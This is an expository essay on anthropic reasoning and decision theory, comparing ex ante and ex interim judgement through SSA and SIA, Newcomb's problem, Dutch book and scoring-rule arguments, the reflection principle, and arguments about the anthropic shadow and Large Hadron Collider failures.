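# Reflective consistency of anthropic reasoning: judging a policy from before or after an agent learns that it exists

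## Two standpoints for judging a decision

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists, or from where, when or as whom one exists. One test of such reasoning is whether a person would have chosen it in advance. A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if someone who used it to choose among procedures would keep it. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how well anthropic reasoning does on this test, partly because it is hard to define "in advance" for someone whose evidence is her own existence.

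Suppose a woman picks one of two revolvers that look alike, knowing that one holds more bullets than the other, and survives several rounds of Russian roulette with it. Someone then offers her money to play another round, and she wonders whether her survival is evidence about which gun she has. *Against Anthropic Shadow* supports the view that her survival makes it more likely that she has the safer gun. One could argue instead that it tells her nothing, since with either gun she could only have found herself alive. She can also ask whether, if she had written herself a note before the first round on how to bet if she survived, it would have said to ignore her survival.

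People ask the same question about humanity. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, starts from the fact that nobody could find a catastrophe in their own past that permanently wiped out life on Earth. Philosophers use "anthropic shadow" to mean both the set of such unobservable histories and the claim that this set makes survival, or the historical record, a poor guide to risk.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

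Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, quote the idea behind anthropic reasoning as the claim that the conditions for our presence as observers restrict what we can expect to observe. They point out that "our presence as observers" has no single interpretation. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives some easy cases and a harder one. Nobody is born on a planet that cannot support life, and anyone alive has had parents, but it is harder to say how probable it is that a person has siblings.

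Many of the hard cases involve self-locating belief, a belief about which person, place or time in the world is one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the notion with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that some shopper was making a mess, and now he also believed that he was that shopper. David Lewis went further and imagined two gods who know every fact about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, and neither knows which of the two he is.

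Two rules for turning such information into probabilities dominate the literature, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made their names standard. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your reference class in the actual world. The reference class is the set of observers you treat as candidates for that draw. It can include every observer or, at its smallest, only those with exactly your evidence, which is called the minimal reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who might be you.

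An example shows how the two standpoints differ. A fair coin toss determines whether a world will contain 10 people or 100, numbered in order of birth. You are one of these people and do not yet know your number.

Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, your existence favours neither world, because both contain observers, so you give the 10-person world a probability of 1/2. Then you learn that you are number 7. The probability of drawing number 7 at random is 1/10 in the 10-person world and 1/100 in the 100-person world. This evidence favours the 10-person world by 10 to 1, which raises your probability for it to 10/11.

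Under SIA, the larger world is more probable before you learn your number. Multiplying each world's prior by its population gives 1/2 × 10 = 5 for the small world and 1/2 × 100 = 50 for the large one, so the small world's probability is 5/55, or 1/11. Learning that you are number 7 favours the small world by 10 to 1, as before. This cancels the large world's advantage and brings the small world's probability back to 1/2.

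SSA with the minimal reference class gives 1/2 at both stages. DiGiovanni (2024) explains in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that under this rule you rule out only the worlds in which nobody has your evidence. Each of the two worlds contains exactly one person who knows she is number 7, so you rule out neither.

| Rule | Probability of the 10-person world, number unknown | After learning "I am number 7" |
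|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in the reference class | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| SSA, minimal reference class | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/11 | 1/2 |

Each of these rules has a drawback. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* runs the same calculation with 1 billion and 1 trillion humans, where SSA with everyone in the class gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for the smaller total. This is the Doomsday argument, in which an early place in the human sequence is evidence that few people will follow. SIA blocks the argument, but someone who uses it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the more populous world merely because she exists. SSA also depends on a reference class that nobody has a clear way to fix. Armstrong observes that widening the class makes SSA behave more like SIA in small problems. In the coin toss, for example, the class could also include a million outsiders who exist however the coin lands and know that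 they are outsiders. You are then almost ten times as likely to find yourself among the numbered people if there are 100 of them than if there are 10, so even before you learn your number, your odds are nearly those that SIA would have given you.

### Acts, policies and copies

Probabilities alone do not determine what an agent should do. In the comments on King's *Anthropically Blind*, an essay against the anthropic shadow, one reader proposes a two-round game played with a revolver that has one bullet and an unknown number of chambers, N. A player who survives both rounds wins R, one who stops after the first wins less, and one who never plays gets even less. Pulling the trigger a second time is an act. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every state of information the player might be in, such as "play the first round, and if alive, stop".

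She can evaluate these from two standpoints. At the earlier standpoint (ex ante) she holds the probabilities she had before the evidence in question arrived, and she scores whole policies with them:

V(policy) = Σ P(w) × U(w, policy)

Here w runs over the possible worlds, P(w) is the earlier probability of each, and U is how well things go in w if she follows the policy. In the revolver game the worlds differ in N and in where the bullet lies. At the later standpoint, which DiGiovanni calls ex interim, she has evidence e and scores only the acts now open to her:

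V(act, given e) = Σ P(w given e) × U(w, act)

In simple cases the two calculations must pick the same act because of how conditional probability is defined. Self-locating evidence complicates the later formula in two places. The player needs a rule such as SSA or SIA to obtain P(w given e), and if the world contains copies of her, she must also decide how much of what happens in w to attribute to her own act.

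Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ on that last point. A follower of CDT judges an act by what it causes, while a follower of EDT judges it by what she expects given that she does it, including what her copies do. Suppose two exact copies of one person are in separate rooms, each with one chocolate and each caring only about how many she has herself. Either can give up her chocolate, in which case the other receives three. Each knows that the other thinks exactly as she does.

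The causal decision theorist assumes she cannot influence her copy's choice. If q is the probability that the copy gives, keeping is worth 1 + 3q chocolates and giving is worth 3q. Keeping is better by one chocolate whatever q is, so both copies keep and each ends with one. The evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as evidence of what her copy chooses. She should expect three chocolates if she gives, since she should then expect her copy to give too, and only one if she keeps, so she gives.

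The choice between CDT and EDT therefore interacts with the choice between SSA and SIA. An agent who uses SIA counts copies when she forms her probabilities, and an evidential decision theorist counts them when she adds up results, so an agent who does both counts them twice. Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally acts like a causal decision theorist who uses SIA, since each counts the copies once. An observer therefore could not tell from their bets which assumption either one uses.

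### Four kinds of consistency

Writers on this subject use several notions of consistency over time, and arguments go wrong when one of them stands in for another.

Dynamic consistency means carrying out later the plan that one judged best earlier, with unchanged preferences. The standard failure comes from a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33/100 chance of $2,500 to a 34/100 chance of $2,400. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, shows how this pattern can lose a player money. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise a switch determines the prize: Y pays $2,400, and X pays $2,500 with probability 33/34. The switch starts at Y. Before noon the player prefers X, so she pays a penny to move the switch.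 If the game continues after the roll, she prefers the certain $2,400 and pays another penny to move it back. She has then lost two cents, and the switch is back at Y. A player who foresees her own reversal might pay somebody to lock the switch at X, which decision theorists call "sophisticated choice". A resolute player would keep to her plan and leave the switch at X without paying for a lock.

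Yudkowsky generalises this to reflective consistency. He calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. The agent might be a program that can rewrite its own source code, or a person comparing philosophies of decision. His main example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. Before the player chooses, the predictor fixes the contents of the opaque box, putting in $1 million if it expects her to take only that box and nothing if it expects her to take both.

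In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who stands in front of the boxes takes both, because her choice cannot alter what is in them and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Before the predictor has examined her, however, a change in how she makes decisions would cause it to fill the opaque box. With a perfect predictor, becoming a one-boxer is then worth $1 million by her own causal standard and staying as she is is worth $1,000, so she would pay up to $999,000 to change. If the predictor is right only 90 percent of the time, a one-boxer can expect $900,000 and a two-boxer $101,000, so she would still pay up to $799,000. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski concludes more generally that a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent, and he calls this a rather strict condition on rationality.

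She may not be dynamically inconsistent as well, because she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at every moment. Only the effect of her decision changes, since a resolution influences the opaque box only if she makes it before the prediction. Yudkowsky accepts that causal decision theorists may dispute the charge of dynamic inconsistency for this reason. He argues that reflective inconsistency is the broader category, because anyone who is dynamically inconsistent wishes that her future self would decide differently, but someone can wish for a different decision procedure without her preferences ever reversing.

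EDT has a matching problem, which Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with $1 million, paid after the study; the other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and comes with nothing. Anyone who eats vanilla also gets $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90 percent of those who picked chocolate had drunk the million-dollar soda, and 90 percent of those who picked vanilla had drunk the other one. An evidential decision theorist at the ice-cream counter picks chocolate because her expected payoff is $900,000 if she picks it and $101,000 if she picks vanilla. Before she drinks anything, however, a binding promise to eat vanilla is no evidence of which soda she will get. The promise leaves her chance of the million at one half and adds $1,000, so she would pay up to $1,000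 to stop herself from later choosing as an evidential decision theorist.

Yudkowsky concedes that such failures do not always count against a theory. Suppose a powerful being threatens to kill your daughter unless you pick a box by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences. Anyone who could rewrite herself to comply should do so, but this is no objection to thinking about consequences. He therefore restricts the test to problems in which the payoff depends only on what an agent decides, not on how she reaches the decision. He believes that Newcomb's problem qualifies. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already defended the causal side in 1978 by arguing that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich without being any more rational for it. Yudkowsky answers that the predictor is indifferent to rationality and responds only to the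 choice it foresees. That answer distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the threat against the daughter, but a causal decision theorist can accept it and still hold that a procedure can be better to have even though the act it produces at the boxes is irrational.

Immunity to sure loss is a separate property. A sure-loss argument, or Dutch book argument, shows that a procedure is faulty because someone who follows it accepts a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a minimal case. Someone has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.51 that a statement is true and 0.51 that it is false. If she prices bets by her credences, she will pay 51 cents for each of two tickets, one worth $1 if the statement is true and the other worth $1 if it is false. She spends $1.02 and collects exactly $1. The encyclopedia's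 full entry, *Dutch Book Arguments*, traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing.

In that example the bookmaker can sell both tickets at once. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla, 2016) describes a diachronic Dutch book as one that spreads the bets over several times, each acceptable when offered. Philosophers use it to defend conditionalization, the rule that your credence in a hypothesis after learning e should be your earlier credence in the hypothesis given e. An agent can be immune to sure loss without being reflectively consistent. The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem leaves with $1,000 and has lost no bet, yet she would have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to have been disposed to take one box.

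The reflection principle, due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, concerns belief rather than decision procedures. It requires your credence today to equal your expected future credence. If you think there is a 40 percent chance that tomorrow's forecast will leave you 80 percent confident of rain, and a 60 percent chance that it will leave you 30 percent confident, you should be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50 percent confident now. Someone who knows that she will conditionalize on what she learns satisfies the principle automatically. As Rescorla recounts, van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates it is open to a diachronic Dutch book. Critics found the principle so implausible that they faulted the Dutch book argument instead. For example, a guest who knows at seven o'clock that by midnight she will be drunk and sure she can drive home safely should not already be sure of it.

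The anthropic rules also differ on whether they satisfy this principle. In the example of a world with 10 or 100 people, an SSA reasoner who includes everyone in the reference class and does not know her number thinks there is a 55 percent chance that it is 10 or lower. If it is, her credence in the small world will rise to 10/11, and otherwise it will fall to zero. The average is 0.55 × 10/11 = 1/2, which is her present credence. SIA also satisfies the principle, with an average of 2/11 × 1/2 = 1/11. Under SSA with the minimal reference class, her credence will be 1/2 if her number is 10 or lower and zero if it is higher, so the average is 0.275, below her present credence of 1/2. She can foresee that learning her number will, on average, lower her confidence in the small world. This drop comes from a rule that rejects ordinary conditionalization on self-locating evidence, not from an impairment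 such as drink. Whether it harms her depends on the bets she faces and on what her copies do with the same bets.

### What "before" can mean

In all these tests someone compares a judgement with one from an earlier standpoint. The comparison means different things in different cases.

Before her first round, the roulette player already exists and lacks only the evidence. She can form a plan and later keep or break it herself. The same is true of the causal decision theorist before the predictor's visit.

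Someone may also exist and lack only the knowledge of which observer she is. A numbered person who has not yet seen her number is in this position, as are Lewis's gods. The subject of the Sleeping Beauty problem is too, in a way, because she wakes without knowing which of two days it is. These people would learn something self-locating, but they really occupy the standpoint from before they learn it.

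The earlier standpoint may also fall before the agent existed, when it could not have made any commitments. Armstrong describes an incubator that creates one person or two identical people, depending on a coin toss. These people have no earlier selves whose commitments they could inherit, so a principle about keeping one's promises does not apply to them. King, who holds that good principles of reasoning should survive reflection, similarly concedes that, strictly speaking, he cannot test his reasoning about nuclear war during the Cold War against an earlier standpoint of his own, because the Cold War happened before he was born. He thinks it unnatural to suppose that the dangers changed at his birth, but that is a claim about which hypotheses are plausible, not one derived from a plan he once made.

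A bet shows how much can depend on which "before" is meant. Suppose everyone whose number is 10 or lower can take a bet that wins $1 if the world holds 10 people and loses $5 if it holds 100. A person who knows that she is number 7, and who uses SSA with everyone in the reference class, expects to gain 10/11 × $1 − 1/11 × $5, or about 45 cents, so she accepts. She would also have approved of this policy before she knew her number. It was worth 25 cents to her then, because she was certain to win $1 in the small world and had only a one-in-ten chance of losing $5 in the large one.

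The same policy can also be judged before anyone exists. The coin is fair, and either ten people will win $1 each or ten people will lose $5 each. The expected total is a loss of $20, but the expected average over everyone in each world is a gain of 25 cents. Nobody exists yet whose own winnings could settle which calculation to use, so whoever judges the policy must first decide whose money counts and how. In Armstrong's treatment, the agents' bets depend mostly on this choice. Agents who want the largest total for all the copies bet as if they believed SIA, and agents who want the highest average bet as if they believed SSA.

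## When the two standpoints must agree

Someone who judges a bet before anybody exists has to decide whose winnings count. A single agent planning for herself usually knows this, and it then follows arithmetically that the best plan matches the best later act. Peter Brown published a proof in 1976, and *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) goes through it line by line.

### The derivation

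Suppose an agent knows that she will receive exactly one of several possible pieces of information and will then choose an act. Her policy assigns an act to each piece. From the earlier standpoint its value is the sum introduced above:

V(policy) = Σ P(w) × U(w, policy)

Take one piece of information, i, and collect the terms for the worlds in which i arrives. She does the same thing in all of them, namely the act a that her policy assigns to i. Together these worlds contribute

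Σ P(w) × U(w, a), summed over the worlds in which i arrives.

For each of these worlds, P(w) equals P(i) × P(w given i), by the definition of conditional probability. Since P(i) is the same in every term, it can come out of the sum:

P(i) × Σ P(w given i) × U(w, a)

The remaining sum is the expected utility of a for someone who has already updated on i. If she changes her planned act for i, only this group of terms changes, and P(i) is a positive number that does not depend on the act. The act that maximizes the group's contribution beforehand therefore also has the highest expected utility after she learns i. The same holds for every other piece of information, so she can build the best policy by choosing the best act for each piece separately.

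For example, box A holds three red balls and one blue, and box B holds one red and three blue. Someone picks a box by tossing a fair coin and draws a ball from that box. The player sees the ball and may then pay $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if the ball came from box A.

After the player draws a red ball, the probability that it came from box A is 3/4, so the ticket is worth $0.75 and buying it gains $0.05 on average. Before the draw, she can evaluate the policy "buy on red". She has a 3/8 chance of drawing red from box A and gaining $0.30, and a 1/8 chance of drawing red from box B and losing $0.70. If the ball is blue, she doesn't buy the ticket. The policy is worth 3/8 × 0.30 − 1/8 × 0.70 = $0.025, which is $0.05 multiplied by the probability of red.

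After a blue ball the ticket is worth only $0.25, so buying it loses $0.45 on average. Before the draw, the policy of buying only on blue therefore has an expected value of −$0.225. Buying whichever colour is drawn has an expected value of −$0.20, and never buying has an expected value of zero. The best of the four policies is to buy only on red, and a player who had made no plan would do the same after seeing the ball.

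### What the proof needs

The proof relies on four conditions.

1. In each world, the agent meets a given state of information at most once. An absent-minded driver who cannot tell one highway exit from the next makes a single choice that takes effect at both, so he cannot evaluate one turn while holding the rest of his journey fixed.
2. The act she chooses on i affects payoffs only in worlds where i arrives. In the problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor rewards you if a coin lands heads, provided it expects you to hand over money on tails. Paying can then be the best policy and still be a pure loss once you have seen tails.
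3. She values outcomes alike at both times, including outcomes in which she is absent. Someone who plans a bet with her heirs in mind, and after surviving counts only the money she will live to spend, puts different utilities into the two sums.
4. Her later beliefs come from the prior she used earlier. Someone who plans with a fair coin's probability of 1/2 and afterwards reweights the worlds by population, as SIA requires, may reject a bet that she planned to take.

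Both sums must also contain the same function U. A causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem violates this requirement even though her preferences stay the same, because she counts the million as an effect of her policy only when she evaluates it before the prediction.

The proof applies to any kind of fact i, such as the colour of a ball or the agent's own survival of a potentially deadly coin toss, as long as the conditions hold.

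Agreement between the standpoints also does not show that either judgement is right. Suppose the player wrongly believes that the person with the boxes picks A nine times out of ten. After a blue ball she still gives A a probability of 0.225/0.3 = 3/4, so she buys the ticket and expects to gain $0.05. She would have approved of this beforehand. But a fair coin actually decides the box, so she loses $0.45 on average each time she buys on blue. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* makes this point about theories that choose the policy first. The essay calls priors that capture nothing about reality "just mistaken beliefs" and argues that the danger grows as the agent judges from further back. Before its own creation, an agent would have known nothing about the universe except what pure reason could tell it.

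### The role of memory

Game theorists have a version of the same result. A player has perfect recall if she remembers every move she has made and everything she has observed. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, observe that a lone player with perfect recall hardly needs to remember her plan. At each point she can work out which plan was best at the start and make the move it prescribes. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, hold that such a player has no reason to make a decision at one time rather than another. They devised the absent-minded driver to show that a plan can be reversed without a change in tastes or information, the causes economists usually give.

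Forgetting can cause trouble even when no situation repeats. In another of their examples, which Halpern and Pass call the match-nature game, a fair coin determines whether nature moves left or right. The player sees the move and can stop with a payoff of 2, or continue. If she continues, she forgets what she saw and has to guess nature's move. If nature moved left, a correct guess pays 3 and a wrong guess loses 6. If nature moved right, a correct guess pays 4 and a wrong guess loses 2.

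Her best plan is to stop if nature moves left, continue if it moves right, and guess "right". This is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Suppose nature then moves left. The plan gives her 2, but she could get 3 by continuing and guessing "left", so she wants to change it. However, she makes her guess in the same state of information whichever way nature moved, so a policy of guessing "left" would also apply when nature moved right. The best plan that includes it is worth only 2.5. Her revision helps only if she remembers making it, and then she could also infer nature's move, which the rules of the game don't allow.

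The proof above still holds for each of her moves on its own. If she expects to guess "right", she gains 2 by stopping after nature moves left and loses 6 by continuing. The conflict appears only when she revises two moves together and the second also takes effect in worlds where she never saw nature move left.

### Three tests for inconsistency

The most direct way to test a decision procedure is to compare its acts with the best policy. Suppose a player's rule gives box A a probability of 0.65 after a red ball, where conditionalization gives 0.75. She refuses the $0.70 ticket, which costs her $0.025 in expectation from the earlier standpoint. A rule that gives 0.72 would pass this test, because she would still buy the ticket, but it would fail if the ticket cost $0.73. Brown showed that, judged by the agent's earlier credences, no updating rule does better than conditionalization, and any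 rule that departs from it does worse in some choices.

This comparison measures how much value is lost when the two standpoints disagree, but it does not show which one is wrong. The player may have updated badly, or she may have had good reason to abandon her prior. The comparison also assumes that everyone agrees on what the outcomes are worth.

The search for a sure loss requires less agreement, since everyone can see that a loss in every possible case is bad. The standard argument for conditionalization has this form. In a 1997 introduction to *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (2010) recalls that he wrote it as a course handout in 1972. He thought the argument was well known but could not find it in print. Teller (1973) published it in *Conditionalization and observation* and acknowledged that it was entirely Lewis's.

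The player whose credence in box A will be 0.65 after a red ball shows how it works. Before the draw, her credence in A given red is 0.75, so she regards these two transactions as fair:

- She pays $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if the box is A, and the bookmaker will refund the price if the ball is blue.
- She bets $0.05 at even odds that the ball will be red.

If the ball is blue, she gets her refund and loses the five-cent bet. If it is red, she wins five cents on the bet, but she now values her ticket at $0.65 and sells it back at that price, losing ten cents. She loses five cents overall whatever the ball's color and whichever box it was. If her rule gave 0.85 after red, the bookmaker would reverse only the ticket trades. She would sell him the ticket for $0.75, again with a refund if the ball is blue, and buy it back for $0.85 if it is red. She would still bet five cents on red, so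 she would again lose five cents overall.

*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) sets out the general theorem and its converse. An agent who plans to update in any way other than conditionalizing is open to a sure loss, while one who plans to conditionalize is safe even from sets of choices that could leave her worse off in some cases and better off in none. The standard argument assumes that she will learn exactly one proposition from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case, that she will be certain of it, and that she already has an opinion about each item on the list. These assumptions hold well enough when, for example, she reads a bathroom scale.

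The argument also assumes that her plan specifies a single response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew finds this unmotivated, since subjective Bayesians allow great freedom in the choice of a prior. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that only someone who follows a rule fixed in advance is exposed to a sure loss, because a bookmaker who cannot foresee how she will change her mind does not know which bets to offer first. McNamara and Zhang argue that Lewis's argument rests on a hidden assumption, and that without it, some intuitive judgements about "if" statements that seem to invite a sure loss may turn out to be safe.

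Philosophers also disagree about why a loss spread over time should matter. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) recounts David Christensen's view that a conflict between a person's earlier and later beliefs is no worse than a conflict between two people's beliefs. A husband and wife who disagree about the weather could also jointly lose money to a bookmaker who bets with each of them, and neither need be irrational. Briggs replies that people could not make inferences or plans unless their earlier and later selves fitted together better than a pair of strangers. That reply is persuasive for someone who makes a plan and later carries it out, but less so when nobody occupied the earlier standpoint.

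A third test scores the agent's forecasts. If she reports a probability q for an event, the squared-error score, also called the Brier score, gives her a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Suppose her true credence is p. Her expected penalty is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what she reports, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p. She therefore expects the lowest penalty if she reports exactly what she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

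Some plausible scores are improper. If the penalty is the distance between the report and the truth, someone with a credence of 0.75 expects a penalty of 0.375 for reporting 0.75 and only 0.25 for reporting 1, so she does better by exaggerating. Under squared error, she expects a penalty of 0.1875 for the honest report and 0.25 for the exaggerated one.

Proper scoring rules also support conditionalization. A rule is proper if an agent, whatever her probabilities, expects them to be the most accurate. A player who reports 0.75 for box A after red and 0.25 after blue expects a squared error of 0.1875. If she ignores the ball and always reports 0.5, she expects 0.25, and if she reports 0.65 after red, her expected error given red is 0.1975. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* shows that Brown's proof still works with accuracy in place of utility. By the agent's earlier credences,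 conditionalization has the best expected score under any proper rule.

James Joyce argued that a good measure of accuracy must have this feature. He reasoned that, for any set of probabilities, someone could learn that they are the objective chances, and it would then be irrational for her to prefer different ones. Alan Hájek has objected to the argument.

Scoring evaluates beliefs separately from preferences, so a philosopher can use it without settling what the agent wants. It therefore cannot detect a fault in how she acts on her beliefs. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, for example, may forecast the contents of the boxes perfectly. The expected score also cannot reveal a bad prior, since the agent calculates the expectation with that prior. Pettigrew describes a stronger result that does not depend on the agent's expectations. If someone plans to violate conditionalization, some other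 combination of earlier and later credences is more accurate in total however things turn out. Someone who scores a group of copies must also decide whether a forecast shared by ten of them counts once or ten times.

### When a person need not trust her later beliefs

If an agent expects her later beliefs to be better informed, it seems natural that she should defer to them now. Van Fraassen's reflection principle makes this a general requirement. In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection*, Frank Arntzenius uses several puzzles to argue that rational people can violate both this principle and conditionalization.

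In one of them, monks toss a fair coin to decide how to escort a traveller to Shangri-La. If it lands heads, they go through the mountains. If it lands tails, they go by sea, and on arrival the monks replace her memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. Suppose she is on the mountain path and so knows that the coin landed heads. She also knows that when she arrives she will be only 50 percent confident of this, because she would have the same memories either way. The reflection principle implies that she should be only 50 percent confident now.

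Nothing goes wrong with her memory if she takes the mountain path, but her doubt on arrival is still reasonable. Suppose someone at the gates of Shangri-La offers her, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if she came by the mountains. On the path she hopes she will buy it, but on arrival she will refuse. Before the coin toss, she would have valued the policy of buying at 0.5 − 0.6 = −$0.10, since the offer comes whichever route she takes. The traveller at the gates and the traveller before the toss therefore agree with each other and disagree with the traveller on the path, who has information that her later self cannot use. The agreement theorem applies to the standpoints before the toss and at the gates, but not to those on the path and at the gates, because she does not form her beliefs at the gates by adding evidence to those she held on the path.

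Not everyone accepts Arntzenius's conclusion. *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2004) and *Identity failure, functional forgetting and bogus stopping* (McCutcheon, 2012) are both replies, and McCutcheon presents his as a defence of conditionalization.

Briggs keeps conditionalization but restricts the reflection principle. On this view, you must defer to your future credence only if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that what you learn will be true. Under some idealising assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of your own present credences, the restricted principle follows from the laws of probability. The restricted principle does not apply to the traveller on the mountain path, because she expects to stop trusting a true memory.

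Few people can be certain that they will always update well, so Briggs also gives a rule for people who doubt it. If you learn that your future credence in a statement will be r, your credence now should be r minus the amount by which you expect r to overstate the support of your evidence. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, the probability of heads is 0.95, because he either knows the answer or has an even chance of guessing it. Your future credence of 1 will overstate the evidence by 0.05, so if you learn now that you will be certain of heads, your current credence in heads should be 0.95.

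Briggs is stricter in another case. A scientist at a small university believes she has made a great discovery, but she knows that most people in her position find good reasons to doubt theirs within three months. Luc Bovens proposed a version of this case as a counterexample to the reflection principle, arguing that expecting contrary evidence is different from having it. Briggs holds that if the scientist really expects sound evidence against her hypothesis, she should lower her confidence now.

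The remaining argument for the reflection principle is a sure-loss argument with the same structure as Lewis's argument for conditionalization. Briggs answers that a sure loss does not always show incoherence. Someone who violates conditionalization has incoherent beliefs over time, and her bets lose in every world compatible with what she learns. Violating the reflection principle shows only that she suspects she will become incoherent. Her bets lose in every world where she has the beliefs that lead her to make them, but the same bets would make a profit in some worlds where she lacks those beliefs. Briggs calls this self-doubt and sees nothing wrong with it in a person who has grounds to expect a lapse.

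That distinction affects the case against SSA with the minimal reference class. Under this view, a numbered person can foresee that her confidence in the small world will drop on average. On Briggs's account this drop is not in itself a fault, because she also foresees that she will not conditionalize in the ordinary way. A critic would have to show that she should conditionalize on a fact such as "I am number 7". Lewis's argument does not establish this directly, because it assumes that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence arrives in each world. But in a world of ten people, one person learns that she is number 7 and another learns that she is number 8.

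## Survival as evidence for an agent who was there from the start

That complication doesn't arise for a woman who plays Russian roulette alone. She existed before the first round, she has no copies, and in each possible world she either survives a given round or does not.

The player can remember empty chambers but never a fatal shot, so if she estimated the danger by counting the deaths in her own record, she would always get zero. *Observer selection effects* calls the general problem anthropic bias, in which estimates of an event's probability go wrong because the event is correlated with our existence. King accepts that she could not have observed anything but her survival, but he rejects the stronger claim that survival therefore should not change her estimate of the danger. Thomas also denies that the first claim supports the second. On standard accounts, what she should believe depends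 on the evidence she has, and it does not matter in itself that she could not easily have had different evidence. *Anthropics made easy?* likewise treats survival as evidence of safety, even in the case of the Cold War.

### The collider argument

The strong claim owes much of its popularity to the Large Hadron Collider. Some people had feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth, perhaps by creating a black hole. In September 2008, a mechanical failure damaged the new collider. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) reported that many commenters had offered the anthropic explanation that if the collider had worked, nobody would be here to discuss it. He thought this was premature because collisions were not yet due, but he asked how many failures, such as 10, 20 or 50, it would take before one should consider such an explanation.

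Z. M. Davis replied with a calculation that starts from odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly. If it is deadly, survivors can only have seen it fail, so Davis gives failure a probability of nearly 1. If it is safe, such delicate equipment might fail one time in five. Each failure therefore favours the deadly hypothesis by 5 to 1, and after 13 failures the collider is more likely to be deadly than safe.

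Another commenter, Simon, found the mistake. Whether the collider breaks down does not depend on whether running it would be deadly. A deadly collider therefore also fails one time in five, and a failure leaves the odds at a billion to one. Davis had assumed survival when calculating the probability of a failure, but not when setting the odds. A safe collider always leaves survivors, while a deadly one leaves them only when it fails, one time in five, so survival alone favours safety by 5 to 1. Among survivors, a failure favours danger by 5 to 1, which cancels the first factor.

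The collider argument depends on the strong claim because that claim removes only the factor that favours safety. In the discussion, Yudkowsky said he assumed survival left the odds unchanged. He attributed the assumption to using SSA without SIA, and added that he knew it was wrong but had no better approach.

One commenter compared the case to a prison with 10,000 inmates. Every morning the guards take away nine-tenths of the remaining prisoners, chosen at random. Some prisoners think the guards free them, and others think the guards shoot them. On the fourth morning you are the only one left. The chance of this was 1 in 10,000 either way, so being the last one left is not evidence about what happened to the others.

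Yudkowsky also asked whether, after 100 failures, you would keep the collider ready and try to run it only after nuclear terrorism or an economic crash. The idea is that survivors would then find themselves in worlds without such disasters. The commenter Yvain considered ten equally likely histories, one of which contains a terrorist attack. Judged beforehand, a policy of running a deadly collider after an attack doesn't prevent the attack. It kills everyone in that history and leaves people in the other nine no better off.

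### King's argument

In *Anthropically Blind*, King applies the earlier standpoint to every case in which an agent might die. His argument has five steps.

1. Before the danger, an agent who maximizes expected utility chooses a policy for her later self.
2. Now change the game. Whenever she would have died, she continues as an agent whose only option is to do nothing. The rest of the world stays as it was, and she assigns it the same utility.
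3. An agent who can only do nothing has the same effect on the world as a dead one. Every policy therefore has the same value in both games, and the same policy is best.
4. Nobody goes out of existence in the changed game. A player who loses a round is still there to know it, so a survivor cannot say that she was bound to observe her own survival.
5. The best policy in the changed game therefore never uses the shadow, and neither does the best policy in the original game.

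King calls the replacement for death "anthropic undeath" and sums up the third step as "ghosts are as good as gone".

The argument relies on the four conditions under which the two standpoints must agree. Step 1 requires an agent who is in each state of information at most once, which holds if she remembers how many rounds she has played. Her choice after surviving must also not affect worlds where she is already dead, though it could if a predictor had set up the game. Step 2 keeps the utilities fixed, including those of outcomes where she is absent. In step 5, the survivor must update from the prior she used when she made the plan. A shadow reasoner violates this condition because she keeps her old odds after surviving.

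The derivation assumed that the agent always receives exactly one of the possible pieces of information, but a dead player receives none. Including a ghost also solves this problem, because she learns that she has lost. She has only one option, so she does not affect the comparison between policies.

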